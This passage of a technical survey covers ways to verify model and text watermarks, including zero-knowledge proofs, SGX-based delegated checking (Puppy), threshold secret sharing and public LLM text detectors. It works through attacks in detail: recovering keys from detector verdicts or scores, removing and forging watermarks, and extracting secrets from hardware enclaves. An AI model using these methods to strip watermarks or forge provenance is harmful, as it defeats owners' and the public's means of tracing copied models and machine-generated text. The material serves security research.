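The prototypes also differ in how much each verdict reveals. Adelsbach and Sadeghi mention a more efficient version of their protocol in which the owner opens C instead of proving that it is not negative, and warn that repeating this for different works allows attacks through the detector. *PVMark* hides the running count of green tokens but publishes the final one, so each proof reveals an exact score. ZKROWNN reveals only whether the error rate is within the limit.

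Only the owner can make these proofs, so a holder cannot query the detector freely. Any number of people can check the same proof about a model without learning more than the first person did. The owner reveals new information by testing an altered copy, and can also reveal information by refusing or failing to provide a proof.

Zero-knowledge proofs do not make the watermark harder to remove. Sheybani and colleagues rely on DeepSigns for resistance to fine-tuning, pruning and overwriting, and did not test removal themselves. A copier who splits and reorders neurons would change the network's structure, so the existing proof circuit would no longer fit. The owner would have to undo the changes before making a proof, and the verifier would have to repeat that work to confirm that the restored network came from the suspect one.

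If a removal attack such as that of Xiao and colleagues succeeds, the detector rejects the copy. Because the proof system guarantees that nobody can prove a false statement, even the rightful owner can then no longer prove that the copy carries the watermark.

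## Trusted hardware, joint computation and secret sharing: tests of delegated verification

With zero-knowledge proofs, only the owner can test a new suspect model, because making the proof requires the watermark key. İşler and colleagues see this as a practical problem for online marketplaces, where one owner may have sold many models and a buyer may want a check at any time. The owner would have to be online for every request and do most of the computing. Puppy, the framework they published in 2023, lets the owner delegate the check when selling the model and then go offline.

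### How Puppy delegates the check

Puppy adds a third party, the prover, which runs a server and helps holders with their checks. Despite the name, it does not make zero-knowledge proofs. When selling a model, the owner:

1. embeds the watermark and encrypts the watermark key with a fresh encryption key k;
2. splits k into two shares;
3. gives the holder the model, an identifier and one share (the "authorization token");
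4. gives the prover the same identifier, the other share and the encrypted watermark key (the "assignment token").

The split uses binary addition without carrying (XOR), as in FedZKP. If k is 1011 and the holder's random share is 0110, the prover's share is 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101. Each share alone is a random string, but adding the two this way gives k.

In the hardware version, the prover's server has an Intel SGX chip with a protected area called an enclave. To test a suspect model:

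1. The holder asks the chip for an attestation, which, as *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) explains, includes a signed hash of the program in the enclave.
2. The holder sends the model, the identifier and their share over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
3. The enclave fetches the prover's token, rebuilds k, decrypts the watermark key and runs the detector.
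4. The enclave returns the verdict to the holder and erases everything else.

İşler and colleagues set six requirements, three practical and three for security.

| Requirement | How the hardware version meets it |
|---|---|
| The holder can check without the owner | The two tokens together replace the owner |
| The holder can check any number of times | A check does not use up the tokens |
| The holder does not need a powerful computer | The detector runs on the prover's server |
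| Only the owner knows the watermark key | Each party has one share, and the enclave erases the key after use |
| Only the holder learns anything about the model | The model travels encrypted and stays inside the enclave |
| Outsiders cannot trace dealings between owner and holder | The holder connects through an anonymous network such as Tor |

Verification is public only to people with a token, so a journalist or court that finds a suspect model would need a token from the owner or help from someone who has one. A token holder also cannot easily prove the verdict to others, because in the basic protocol the enclave returns it without a signature they could check.

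### What the two prototypes cost

İşler and colleagues converted four symmetric watermarks to the hardware version, including the trigger set of Adi and colleagues. The other three were for numerical databases, general datasets and images, with keys of about 80 bytes, 2 KB and 240 KB. These checks took milliseconds or less, plus about 6.5 milliseconds to set up the connection.

The neural network check took about 15 seconds, with each step 10 to 100 times slower than outside the enclave. This was mainly because the software needed to run the network takes up several hundred megabytes, while the enclave had only about 100 MB of usable protected memory. The processor therefore had to keep encrypting data, moving it out and bringing it back. The 100 trigger images take up only about 17 MB. All these times exclude sending the model over a network, because both parties ran on one machine.

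The second prototype needs no special hardware. The holder and the prover jointly run the detector using Yao's garbled circuits, in which the prover builds the encrypted circuit and the holder evaluates it. İşler and colleagues tested this only on the dataset watermark, the fastest of the four. One check took about 16 seconds, compared with 0.1 milliseconds in the enclave, and required 1.9 GB of communication.

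Even this result depended on moving two steps out of the protected computation. One of them compares the number of matches with the threshold, so whoever performs it sees the exact score as well as the verdict.

For neural networks, the same method would need roughly 1.5 GB of communication to check the 256-bit weight watermark of Uchida and colleagues, which is similar to the dataset test. The check takes 147,456 multiplications, and multiplying two private 16-bit numbers in a garbled circuit takes a few hundred gates and about 10 KB of communication. A ResNet-18 needs around half a billion multiplications for each small image, so 100 triggers would take roughly 500 terabytes. Other two-party methods multiply much more efficiently, and İşler and colleagues leave more efficient methods to future work.

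### Who still has to be honest

Puppy assumes an honest owner. A dishonest owner could hand out tokens that do not work, or tokens for a watermark key made to fit someone else's model. İşler and colleagues suggest requiring the owner to prove that each message is correct, but have not worked out how. The commitments described earlier would also help.

The security proof also assumes that an attacker controls the holder or the prover, but not both. The two tokens together do reveal the watermark key, since the enclave recovers it from them, although İşler and colleagues write in one place that they reveal nothing about it. A dishonest prover could therefore buy a copy of the model under another name, receive a holder's token with it and decrypt the key on their own computer. Dividing the prover's share among several provers would make this harder, because the buyer would then need enough of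 them to cooperate.

The two-party version uses Yao's method, which in its basic form protects the inputs only if both parties follow the protocol. A dishonest prover could build a circuit that always outputs "no watermark". İşler and colleagues want security against parties who deviate from the protocol in any way, but they omit the formal proof for the two-party version.

Neither version checks which model the holder submits. This does not matter when the holder is a buyer who wants to know where a model came from, but a thief under investigation could submit a different model.

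### Attacks on trusted hardware

İşler and colleagues do not analyse attacks that extract secrets from the hardware. Such attacks have since become cheaper and more powerful. The processor encrypts an enclave's data before storing it in the server's ordinary memory chips, but *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that current server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way. An attacker who watches the memory traffic can recognise repeated values and work out secrets from them.

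In 2025 researchers did this with an interposer, a small device that fits between a memory module and its slot. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks worked on third-generation Xeon processors. A third attack, TEE.fail, worked on the later generations that use DDR5 memory. SecurityWeek reports that the TEE.fail device costs under $1,000 and that the attack also breaks attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, which an owner might otherwise use to check larger models.

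The attacker needs physical access to the server and, for TEE.fail, control of its operating system (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). This may reassure a company that rents servers from a cloud provider it trusts. In Puppy, however, the prover may own the server, and the enclave is supposed to keep the secret from the prover.

TEE.fail can also extract the key that certifies a processor's attestations, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026). A prover with that key could make an ordinary program look like a genuine enclave. The next holder to request a check would send that program their share and the model, and the prover could decrypt the watermark key after this single check.

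To speed up the neural network check, İşler and colleagues recommend Intel's Ice Lake processors, which have more protected memory. But these belong to the third Xeon generation, which WireTap and Battering RAM broke. According to *TEE Anchor*, Intel's consumer version of SGX resisted such attacks because its encryption changed with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance.

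Researchers found further weaknesses in 2026:

- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret from which they derive their attestation keys. It uses only software, so the attacker does not need to open the server.
- SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can divert connections of the kind Puppy uses, which combine attestation with ordinary web encryption. The user verifies a genuine server but sends the data to a malicious one. Researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.
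- De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built an interposer that discards data on its way to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. On Intel TDX, which protects whole virtual machines, they used it to forge attestation reports.

Intel is also retiring SGX, the technology that Puppy used. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) reports that Xeon 7 will be the last processor with SGX, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* names TDX as the replacement. A version of Puppy built for TDX would face both TEE.fail and DDRop.

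### Submitting altered copies

The basic protocol does not stop a holder from submitting altered copies until the detector rejects one. An owner who runs every check can refuse more after a certain number, but Puppy removes the owner from the process and is designed to allow unlimited checks. İşler and colleagues acknowledge the problem, though they think some watermarks may not be vulnerable, and propose limiting how often anyone can check the same model within a given period.

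Such a limit would conflict with the other requirements, because the prover cannot see the submitted model or the holder's identity and so can count requests only by the watermark's identifier. If many buyers share one identifier, a single attacker can use up the quota and prevent the others from checking. An owner can avoid this by giving each buyer a separately marked copy with its own identifier, but colluding buyers could still combine their quotas.

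The prover also has to enforce the limit honestly. Moving the counter into the enclave might not be enough, because the attested hash identifies the program but not which copy is running. A prover who works with the attacker could start several copies, each with its own counter.

To save work, İşler and colleagues also let the prover store earlier verdicts and reuse them for similar submissions. This could stop an attacker from getting a new verdict for each small change. However, the holder calculates the similarity and could misstate it to force a new check, unless the protocol also requires proof that the calculation is correct.

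### Hiding the key from the judge

Other researchers kept a central judge but tried to reduce how much the parties must trust it. In the simplest protocol in *Regulating Ownership Verification for Deep Neural Networks* (2021), a notary receives the watermark key and access to the suspect model, runs the detector and publishes the result. *Watermarking in Secure Federated Learning* (2022) also relies on a fully trusted arbitrator, but the owner sends it only part of the trigger set and keeps the rest for later disputes.

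Kapusta and colleagues (2021), in *A Protocol for Secure Verification of Watermarks Embedded into Machine Learning Models*, consider both a judge who follows the rules but is curious about the secret and a dishonest one. In their protocol, the parties check the watermark on encrypted data through multi-party computation, which generalises the two-party method. The watermark stays confidential, and the protocol also helps detect evasion by the holder. This matters for trigger sets because, as Hitaj and Mancini showed, a holder who sees the queries can train a detector to recognise them.

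A single verification centre remains a weak point even if it never sees the key. *Regulating Ownership Verification for Deep Neural Networks* warns that attackers could overload it with requests and halt all verification.

### A community that votes

*Merkle-Sign* (Li, Wang and Liew, 2021) replaces the judge with a community of verifiers. Each member tests the suspect model independently, and the community then votes, so a few dishonest members cannot decide the outcome. The scheme is for federated learning. Each model author chooses a key, and the server coordinating the training embeds a separate watermark for each author.

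Every voter has to see the key of the author making the claim. Li, Wang and Liew call the resulting danger a "spoil attack", in which someone learns the key during a check, trains the model until the watermark disappears and sells the result. They knew of no existing watermark that could withstand it. Their measurements on a ResNet-50 directly test an attacker who has the key:

| Watermark | Time to remove one watermark with its key | Other watermarks that still worked afterwards |
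|---|---|---|
| Replaced weights (a simplified form of Uchida and colleagues) | 21 ms | 100% |
| Random triggers | 312 ms | 59–66% |
| Triggers with extreme pixel values | 320 ms | 64–68% |
| Triggers from their own generator (ATGF) | 303 ms | 98–100% |

Training this network for one epoch took 44 to 200 seconds, so removing a watermark with its key took less than a hundredth of an epoch. Li, Wang and Liew do not report the model's accuracy after the attack. Their generator gave each author only five triggers, and removing a set of 100 would probably take longer. Still, the removal times are far below the ten epochs estimated earlier from the piracy experiments.

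They treat each key as usable only once, so one model needs many watermarks. To measure the capacity of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, they kept adding watermarks until its error rate doubled from 8.5% to 17%. It held about 600 random-trigger watermarks and at least 10,000 of the simplified weight watermarks. Few owners would accept twice as many errors, so the practical limits are lower.

Adi and colleagues propose releasing one backdoor per check, which relies on the backdoors being independent. The last column of the table also casts doubt on that assumption. Removing one set of random triggers also disabled 34% to 41% of the other authors' watermarks, although the attacker had not seen their keys. The network had probably learned to treat all such images similarly. Li, Wang and Liew therefore generate more varied triggers with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct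 images.

Authors can also vouch for one another. Before publishing the model, the server hashes all their keys into a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. It publishes the root with a date. An author can later show that a key is in the tree by revealing that key and a short chain of hashes, while keeping the other keys secret. If an attacker has removed one author's watermark, a co-author can prove that their own watermark is still in the model and that both keys are in the same tree, but this exposes the co-author's key to the voters as well.

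### Splitting one key among many owners

The threshold watermark of Bakr and colleagues lets the K participants who train a model together share one watermark and check it without anyone seeing the whole key. It uses the cosine test described earlier, in which the key is a secret direction τ. Any t participants can run the test, while fewer than t learn nothing about τ from their shares. For a model trained by five hospitals, Bakr and colleagues suggest t = 3, so that no hospital can claim the model or remove the watermark alone.

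Shamir's secret sharing splits τ among the clients. For t = 2, each number in τ becomes the starting height of a straight line with a random slope, and client i receives the line's height at position i. Recovering the starting height takes two of these points. For larger t, the scheme uses curves that take t points to determine.

The calculation works on the toy weights used for zero-knowledge proofs, θ = (3, 1, 2, −2). Let τ = (1, 1, 1, 1) and let the random slopes be (2, 0, 1, 3). The first two clients receive

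- s₁ = (3, 1, 2, 4)
- s₂ = (5, 1, 3, 7)

Each client computes the weighted sum of the model's weights with their own share:

- θ · s₁ = 9 + 1 + 4 − 8 = 6
- θ · s₂ = 15 + 1 + 6 − 14 = 8

To find the starting height of a line from its heights at positions 1 and 2, one doubles the first and subtracts the second. The same rule gives the weighted sum for the hidden key, 2 × 6 − 8 = 4. This matches the direct calculation θ · τ = 3 + 1 + 2 − 2 = 4, although nobody has reassembled τ. In general,

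θ · τ = Σᵢ λᵢ (θ · sᵢ)

where the multipliers λᵢ depend only on which clients take part. Each client contributes one number, and a secure addition protocol reveals only the total. Dividing by the lengths of θ and τ gives the cosine. This method suits detectors based on weighted sums. A trigger set would require a joint computation of the whole network.

The watermark's score stayed above the detection threshold of z = 4 with up to 128 clients on all three image collections. For comparison, Bakr and colleagues let each client embed a separate watermark at four times the strength setting. Averaging the clients' updates diluted these watermarks, whose scores fell below the threshold with 16 or more clients.

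They also tested removal on models trained by 32 clients:

- Storing the weights as 4-bit numbers did not remove the watermark.
- Deleting up to 90% of the weights lowered the score but left it above 4. Bakr and colleagues did not retrain the pruned models, as a real copier probably would to restore accuracy.
- Fine-tuning for 100 epochs on 1% to 20% of the training data also left the score above 4, while accuracy fell considerably. They used the same learning rate as in the original training, so a gentler attack might preserve more accuracy.
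- An attacker who estimated τ from copies saved during training could push the score below 4, but only with a severe loss of accuracy.
- Distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the old one, was the only attack that reliably removed the watermark. With less than 20% of the training data, it did not produce an accurate model.

Unlike these attackers, any t clients can reconstruct τ from their shares and subtract the watermark, so any group that can check the watermark can also remove it. Raising t makes collusion harder to organise but also makes legitimate checks harder.

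The scheme thus lets a group of owners verify the watermark, but outsiders cannot do so on their own. An outsider needs at least t clients to take part and has to trust the numbers they report. If the second client in the example reported 1 instead of 8, the total would be 11 instead of 4, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error. Bakr and colleagues assume that clients follow the protocol, and they consider collusion only among fewer than t clients.

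Their commitment to τ does not remove the need for this trust. It can show that the clients fixed the key before training, but to check it, they have to reconstruct τ, which exposes the secret the shares were protecting. The commitment also relies on a trusted dealer to create τ, distribute the shares and delete the original. Clients can generate the shares without a dealer, but that version, as printed, produces no commitment. Each check also shows the group the exact score, and repeated scores can reveal a key.

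The zero-knowledge protocol of Adelsbach and Sadeghi could let an outsider check each client's report without seeing the client's share, if the clients had published commitments to their shares before training. The protocol could apply because each report is a weighted sum of secret numbers with public weights. Every check would still require t clients to be online.

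## Measurements of what repeated answers from a detector reveal

Zero-knowledge proofs, enclaves and secret sharing hide the watermark key but not the result of a check, and each result reveals some information about the key. Someone who can submit many inputs of their choice can combine the results to learn more. How many results they need depends largely on whether the detector returns a yes-or-no verdict, a total score or a separate score for each part of the input.

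### Finding a key from verdicts

Researchers studied this problem in the 1990s, when they expected the public to have access to watermark detectors for images, music and video. Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz wrote about tampering with public watermarks in 1997. In 1998, Kalker, Linnartz and van Dijk asked in *Watermark estimation through detector analysis* whether someone could deduce the secret from a sealed detector's behaviour, and how much work that would take.

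This line of research produced the sensitivity attack, which is easiest to understand for a detector that compares a weighted sum with a threshold. A small change to the input does not alter the verdict when the sum is far above the threshold. But if the sum is exactly at the threshold, any change that lowers it turns acceptance into rejection, so an attacker can tell from the verdict which way the sum moved.

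Suppose a detector multiplies the weights (3, 1, 2, −2) by the matching entries of the secret key (1, −1, 1, −1) and adds the results, which gives 3 − 1 + 2 + 2 = 6. It accepts sums of 6 or more. If the attacker adds 1 to the first weight, the sum becomes 7 and the detector accepts, so the first entry of the key is positive. If they add 1 to the second weight instead, the sum becomes 5 and the detector rejects, so the second entry is negative. Two more verdicts give the remaining signs. If every entry is 1 or −1, as in many spread-spectrum watermarks, the signs reveal the whole key.

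A real attacker first has to find an input at the threshold, and the key's entries may differ in size as well as sign, but the amount of work still grows slowly with the signal's size. El Choubassi and Moulin (2005), in *New sensitivity analysis attack*, estimated a spread-spectrum watermark in at most n + 1 operations for a signal with n values. According to *On the fundamental tradeoff between watermark detection performance and robustness* (2006), the number of detector operations is generally proportional to the signal's size for a wide class of detectors, so replacing the weighted sum with a more complicated calculation may not help much.

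### One equation per score

A detector that returns the exact sum makes the attacker's task easier. If the attacker submits a model with weights θ and receives the score s, they know that

θ₁τ₁ + θ₂τ₂ + … + θ_dτ_d = s

Only the d entries of the secret direction τ are unknown. Each further model's score gives another linear equation in these entries, so scores from d linearly independent models determine all of them. In the toy example, d is 4, so four such scores give the whole key. Adding 1 to the second weight lowers the score from 6 to 5, so the second entry is −1.

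Publishing several sums at once reveals more of the secret with each check. In the 256-bit watermark of Uchida and colleagues, each bit has its own secret row of 576 numbers. If a detector returned all 256 sums, each check would supply one equation for every row, and 576 checks would determine all 147,456 entries of the secret matrix.

The cosine score of Bakr and colleagues also gives linear equations. Let u be the secret direction scaled to length 1. Then

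θ · u = |θ| · (μ + σz)

and an attacker who knows μ and σ can calculate the right-hand side from the published z. With about 9,800 marked weights, 9,800 scores reveal u exactly.

An attacker can also make use of fewer scores. After k scores for random independent changes, the best estimate of u has a cosine of about √(k/d) with the true direction. A model with score z has a cosine of about z/√d with the key. By the 1/ρ rule from the mathematical analysis, removing the watermark with this estimate takes a change of relative length

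(z/√d) / √(k/d) = z/√k

compared with the length of the weights. For a model with z = 20, 100 scores lead to a change twice as long as the weights themselves, which would almost certainly destroy the model. A thousand scores reduce this to 63%, and 9,800 scores to 20%, the same as for someone who has the key.

The number of marked weights, d, cancels out of the result. A larger network makes the exact key harder to recover, but it does not by itself make a watermark with a given z-score harder to remove. The additional weights help if the owner uses them to reach a higher z-score. At z = 100, an attacker would need 25 times as many detector scores as at z = 20 to achieve the same relative change.

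These figures are calculated from the geometry of weighted sums. No experiment appears to have counted such queries against a watermarked network or tested whether the network stays accurate after the resulting change. The calculation does not apply to trigger sets, because a network's answers do not depend linearly on its weights. A published count of matching triggers would still show how many triggers each change affected, while a verdict shows only whether the count crossed the threshold.

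### Verdicts, rounding, noise and limits

A verdict depends only on the score, so a series of verdicts cannot reveal more than the corresponding scores. But an attacker can reconstruct a score by binary search. El Choubassi and Moulin calculate in *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks* that K verdicts narrow a score's possible range by a factor of 2ᴷ, so measuring L scores takes K × L verdicts. With ten verdicts per score, enough to narrow each range about a thousandfold, the 9,800 scores in the example would take about 98,000 verdicts. Returning only verdicts therefore multiplies the attacker's work by about ten, but the work remains proportional to the number of unknowns.

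Rounding the score has a similar effect. For the cosine watermark, a random change with 10% of the weights' norm typically moves z by about 0.1, so rounding z to whole numbers would usually hide the change. The attacker could submit much larger changes, since even a ruined model gives a valid equation. A verifier can prevent this by first testing whether the submitted model works, but the attacker can still look for a working model at which the rounded score changes and treat that point as a threshold.

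Random noise in the answers also delays the attacker without stopping them. In El Choubassi and Moulin's model, the variance of the attacker's estimate is inversely proportional to the number of measurements, so if the noise doubles in size, the attacker needs four times as many measurements for the same accuracy.

They also studied how much reliability a designer has to give up for this security. In their image example, the most reliable detector gave the attacker 3,183 units of Fisher information per measurement. Fisher information is a standard measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown. A detector deliberately mismatched to the statistics of the images gave only about 412 units, so the attacker would need nearly eight times as many measurements. With the mismatched detector, the bound on detection errors shrinks only 6% more slowly as the signal gets longer. This is a good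 trade for the designer, but an attacker with unlimited access could take the extra measurements.

Limiting queries stops an attacker from improving the estimate. If an attacker could obtain only 100 scores for the model with z = 20, the calculation above suggests that they could not remove the watermark and still have a working model. But the limit must apply to the combined queries of everyone who might cooperate, and it is incompatible with the unlimited checks that Puppy was designed to allow.

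### A measurement on watermarked text

The closest experiment concerns watermarks in generated text. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, measured how much a public detector helps attackers at four levels of access:

- no detector at all;
- a verdict of "watermarked" or "not watermarked";
- a p-value, the probability that an unmarked text would score at least as high;
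- a separate score for every token.

The watermarked texts were answers by the language model Qwen2.5-7B to 1,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions and human answers. The watermarked answers averaged about 360 tokens. The goal of the removal attacks was to make the detector reject these texts, and the goal of the forgery attacks was to make it accept human-written ones. The detector's false positive rate was one in 1,000.

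Their main watermark, Gumbel-max, uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to assign each possible next token a random-looking number r between 0 and 1. The language model picks a token that combines a high probability with a high r. To test a text, the detector recalculates r for each token and adds up the values of −log(1 − r). The total tends to be larger for marked text, and token scores show directly how much each token contributes to it.

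The table shows how often attacks succeeded against the version with one key.

| Attack | No detector | Verdict | Token scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Removal by replacing up to 10% of words | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Forgery by replacing up to 10% of words | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |

Rephrasing removed most watermarks without any detector, so access to a detector's verdict could raise the removal rate by only 11 percentage points. Attackers mainly used the verdict to decide when to stop, which let them change the text less. Average distortion across the four watermarks tested was 0.046 with a verdict and 0.054 without a detector, where 0 means an unchanged text. Forgery with a verdict succeeded at a rate close to chance, because a detector with this false positive rate will occasionally accept one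 of several attempts.

Token scores helped attackers much more, especially where uninformed attacks had nearly always failed. For a one-key green-list watermark, they raised the success rate of forgery by rephrasing from 0.4% to 78.6%. Milis and colleagues conclude that a provider should not release a fully transparent detector.

They expect p-values to be almost as revealing as token scores. Anyone who knows the detection formula can convert a p-value back into a total score, and the difference between the totals for two texts that differ by one token gives an approximate score for that token. An exact p-value therefore reveals much more than a verdict, although an attacker needs at least twice as many queries as with token scores.

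### Publishing one of two keys

As a remedy, Milis and colleagues use two keys and publish one, a design related to the partial key of Hartung and Girod. For each token, the language model uses one of the two keys, selected at random with equal probability. The public detector uses only the published key, while the provider's detector combines the scores from both. The public detector is weaker because only about half the tokens carry its signal. It misses 9.0% of untouched watermarked texts, compared with 1.7% for the provider's detector.

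An attacker guided by the public detector changes the public score much more than the private one. The provider looks for this imbalance by computing

T = S_pub − S_priv

where S_pub and S_priv are the text's total scores under the two keys. In an untouched text the keys are interchangeable, so each token's contribution to T is equally likely to be positive or negative. Suppose a four-token text has contributions of −3, −1, −2 and −4, which add up to −10. Of the 16 ways to assign signs to these numbers, only one gives a total of −10 or lower, so the p-value is 1/16. For real texts, the provider draws 50,000 random sets of signs and counts how many give a total at least as extreme as T.

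The provider runs the combined watermark test first. If the test rejects the text, the provider checks for an unusually low public score, which suggests removal. If the test accepts the text, the provider checks for an unusually high public score, which suggests forgery. Each test has a false positive rate of one in 1,000, so an ordinary unmarked text has about a two in 1,000 chance of a false alarm.

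The next table shows results for attackers who had the public key's token scores. "Caught" is the share of texts with a wrong combined verdict that the imbalance test flagged. The last column shows how often attackers without a detector beat the combined test.

| Attack | Fooled public test | Fooled combined test | Caught | Escaped both | No detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, rephrasing | 100% | 100% | 36.6% | 63.4% | 82.0% |
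| Removal, 10% of words | 99.8% | 79.3% | 59.1% | 32.4% | 6.7% |
| Removal, 20% of words | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1% | 2.9% | 26.9% |
| Forgery, strongly guided rephrasing | 95.4% | 75.4% | 72.9% | 20.4% | About 0% |
| Forgery, 20% of words | 99.3% | 84.9% | 77.9% | 18.8% | About 0% |

The public key helped attackers remove the watermark when they made few changes but hindered them when they made many, because larger guided changes left a clearer imbalance. Forgery remained a risk, since about one in five attempts escaped both tests in these cases.

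Attackers who knew about the imbalance test did better. In the most successful removal by rephrasing, 98.7% of texts escaped, and the test caught only 0.7% of those that had fooled the combined test. In the most successful forgery by word replacement, 44.7% escaped, and the test caught 36.0%. These attackers needed at least the public p-value. The split therefore limits what an attacker gains from the public key, but a careful attacker can avoid much of the second test.

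The imbalance test caught none of the word-replacement attacks that used only verdicts, because attackers who cannot see scores weaken both keys equally. But these attackers tend to stop too early. When they could replace up to 40% of the words and stopped as soon as the public verdict changed, they fooled the public test in 99.1% of cases but the combined test in only 10.4%. When they went on to make three times as many replacements, within the same limit, 68.4% of the texts escaped both tests. Replacing the full 40% without using a detector let 75.3% escape.

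This favours a public service that returns only verdicts, but the public would then have to trust its operator. If people are to run the detector themselves, the provider has to publish the key, and anyone with it can compute token scores. The combined test and the imbalance test also stay private. If the provider claims that a text that passed the public test is a forgery, outsiders cannot check that claim without further evidence, such as a zero-knowledge proof of the private result.

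### A proof for batches of queries

A detector can also be designed so that its answers reveal very little about the long-term key. Lee and Chang (2026) proved such a result for generated images in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*. The image generators they study start from a list of d random numbers, with d = 16,384 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. The watermark sets the signs of these numbers, and the detector estimates the numbers from the finished image and reads their signs.

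An earlier defence multiplied the list by a secret matrix so that attackers would not know which changes flip signs. It came with a proof of security against attackers who see watermarked images but have no detector. Lee and Chang recovered the matrix from a detector's yes-or-no answers, using d² queries (about 268 million), one for each entry in the matrix. The average cosine similarity between the recovered and true directions was between 0.87 and 0.99, depending on how many errors the detector tolerated. The attack took about 23 hours on five graphics processors. Since every image uses the same matrix, an attacker has to recover it only once.

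Their own scheme combines a long-term secret transformation with a fresh one for each image. Half of the signs depend only on the long-term secret and carry a random value from which the detector rebuilds the fresh transformation. The fresh transformation hides the other half, where the detector tolerates fewer errors. Changes made without knowledge of either transformation spread evenly over both halves, so the half hidden by the fresh transformation fails first, and the rejection reveals almost nothing about the long-term secret. For d = 16,384, the two error tolerances must differ by at least 3.7 percentage points.

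Lee and Chang prove that an attacker who can change the list by a length ε has essentially no better chance of removing the watermark than someone who adds random noise of length √2 · ε. The factor √2 arises because an attacker might concentrate a change of the same length on half of the dimensions, which makes the change to each number √2 times as large. When Lee and Chang tried their recovery attack on the new scheme, the average cosine was at most 0.01, close to the 0.008 expected from guessing.

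The proof covers attackers who choose all their queries before seeing any answers. An adaptive attacker, who chooses each query based on earlier answers, could probably learn the fresh transformation first and then isolate the long-term one. Lee and Chang leave a defence against this to future work and suggest rate limits in the meantime. They point out that attackers can spread a prepared batch over many accounts but must send adaptive queries one after another.

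The attacker in the proof also receives the target image only after the queries have ended, so the theorem does not cover someone who repeatedly submits altered versions of the image they want to clean. Finally, the theorem measures changes to the list of starting numbers, so it does not cover attacks that exploit the step from the image back to that list. Lee and Chang tested some of these attacks experimentally.

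### From texts and images to models

A fresh secret for each image is useful because a provider generates many images. The owner of a neural network may have only one model to protect, and a copier would direct every query at it. Lee and Chang's proof does not cover this case. An owner who gives each customer a separately marked copy could use a similar design, so that checks of one copy reveal little about the others, though a customer could still study their own copy.

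*A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (2020) describes how the owner of a model with a trigger set can test a different group of triggers each time, so that each check uses new secrets. This would also limit what an attacker can learn from hidden checks, because answers about one group would not directly apply to the next. However, the supply of triggers is limited, and the groups may not be fully independent.

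Queries about models can take far longer than queries about text. The text detector of Milis and colleagues took about 44 milliseconds per text, while the neural network check in Puppy took about 15 seconds. At 15 seconds each, 9,800 checks would take less than two days on one machine, but 268 million would take more than a century. A weight watermark that needs only a weighted sum would be much faster to check. With zero-knowledge proofs, the owner can also refuse to test altered copies.

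The attackers' aims also differ. Someone who rephrases a text can change nearly every token as long as the meaning stays the same, and rephrasing alone removed most of the one-key watermarks. The nearest equivalent for a model is distillation, which takes data and computing power. Access to a detector adds little when a copier can already remove the watermark easily, as Xiao and colleagues did with several trigger-based schemes. If uninformed attacks fail, the results for replacing 10% of words may be a better guide to how much a detector helps. In those tests, token scores made removal far more successful, while verdicts hardly helped.

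A verdict may still be more useful to someone attacking a model than these figures suggest. A copier can privately measure accuracy as often as they like while changing the model, and needs the detector only to learn when the watermark is gone. They can then stop before losing more accuracy than necessary, just as the text attackers used verdicts to preserve more of the original wording. An experiment on models would have to measure how the accuracy an attacker retains depends on the number of verdicts they receive, starting with attacks that already work without a detector.

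An owner could also try splitting the key for a model by embedding two random directions with equal strength, publishing one and keeping the other secret. Because the two would be nearly at right angles, subtracting the public direction would leave the private one almost intact, and the difference between their scores would indicate tampering. But the owner would have to show that ordinary fine-tuning weakens both directions equally, because otherwise fine-tuning alone could produce such a difference. To convince an outsider after someone had removed the public watermark, the owner would have to reveal the private direction or prove its score in zero knowledge.
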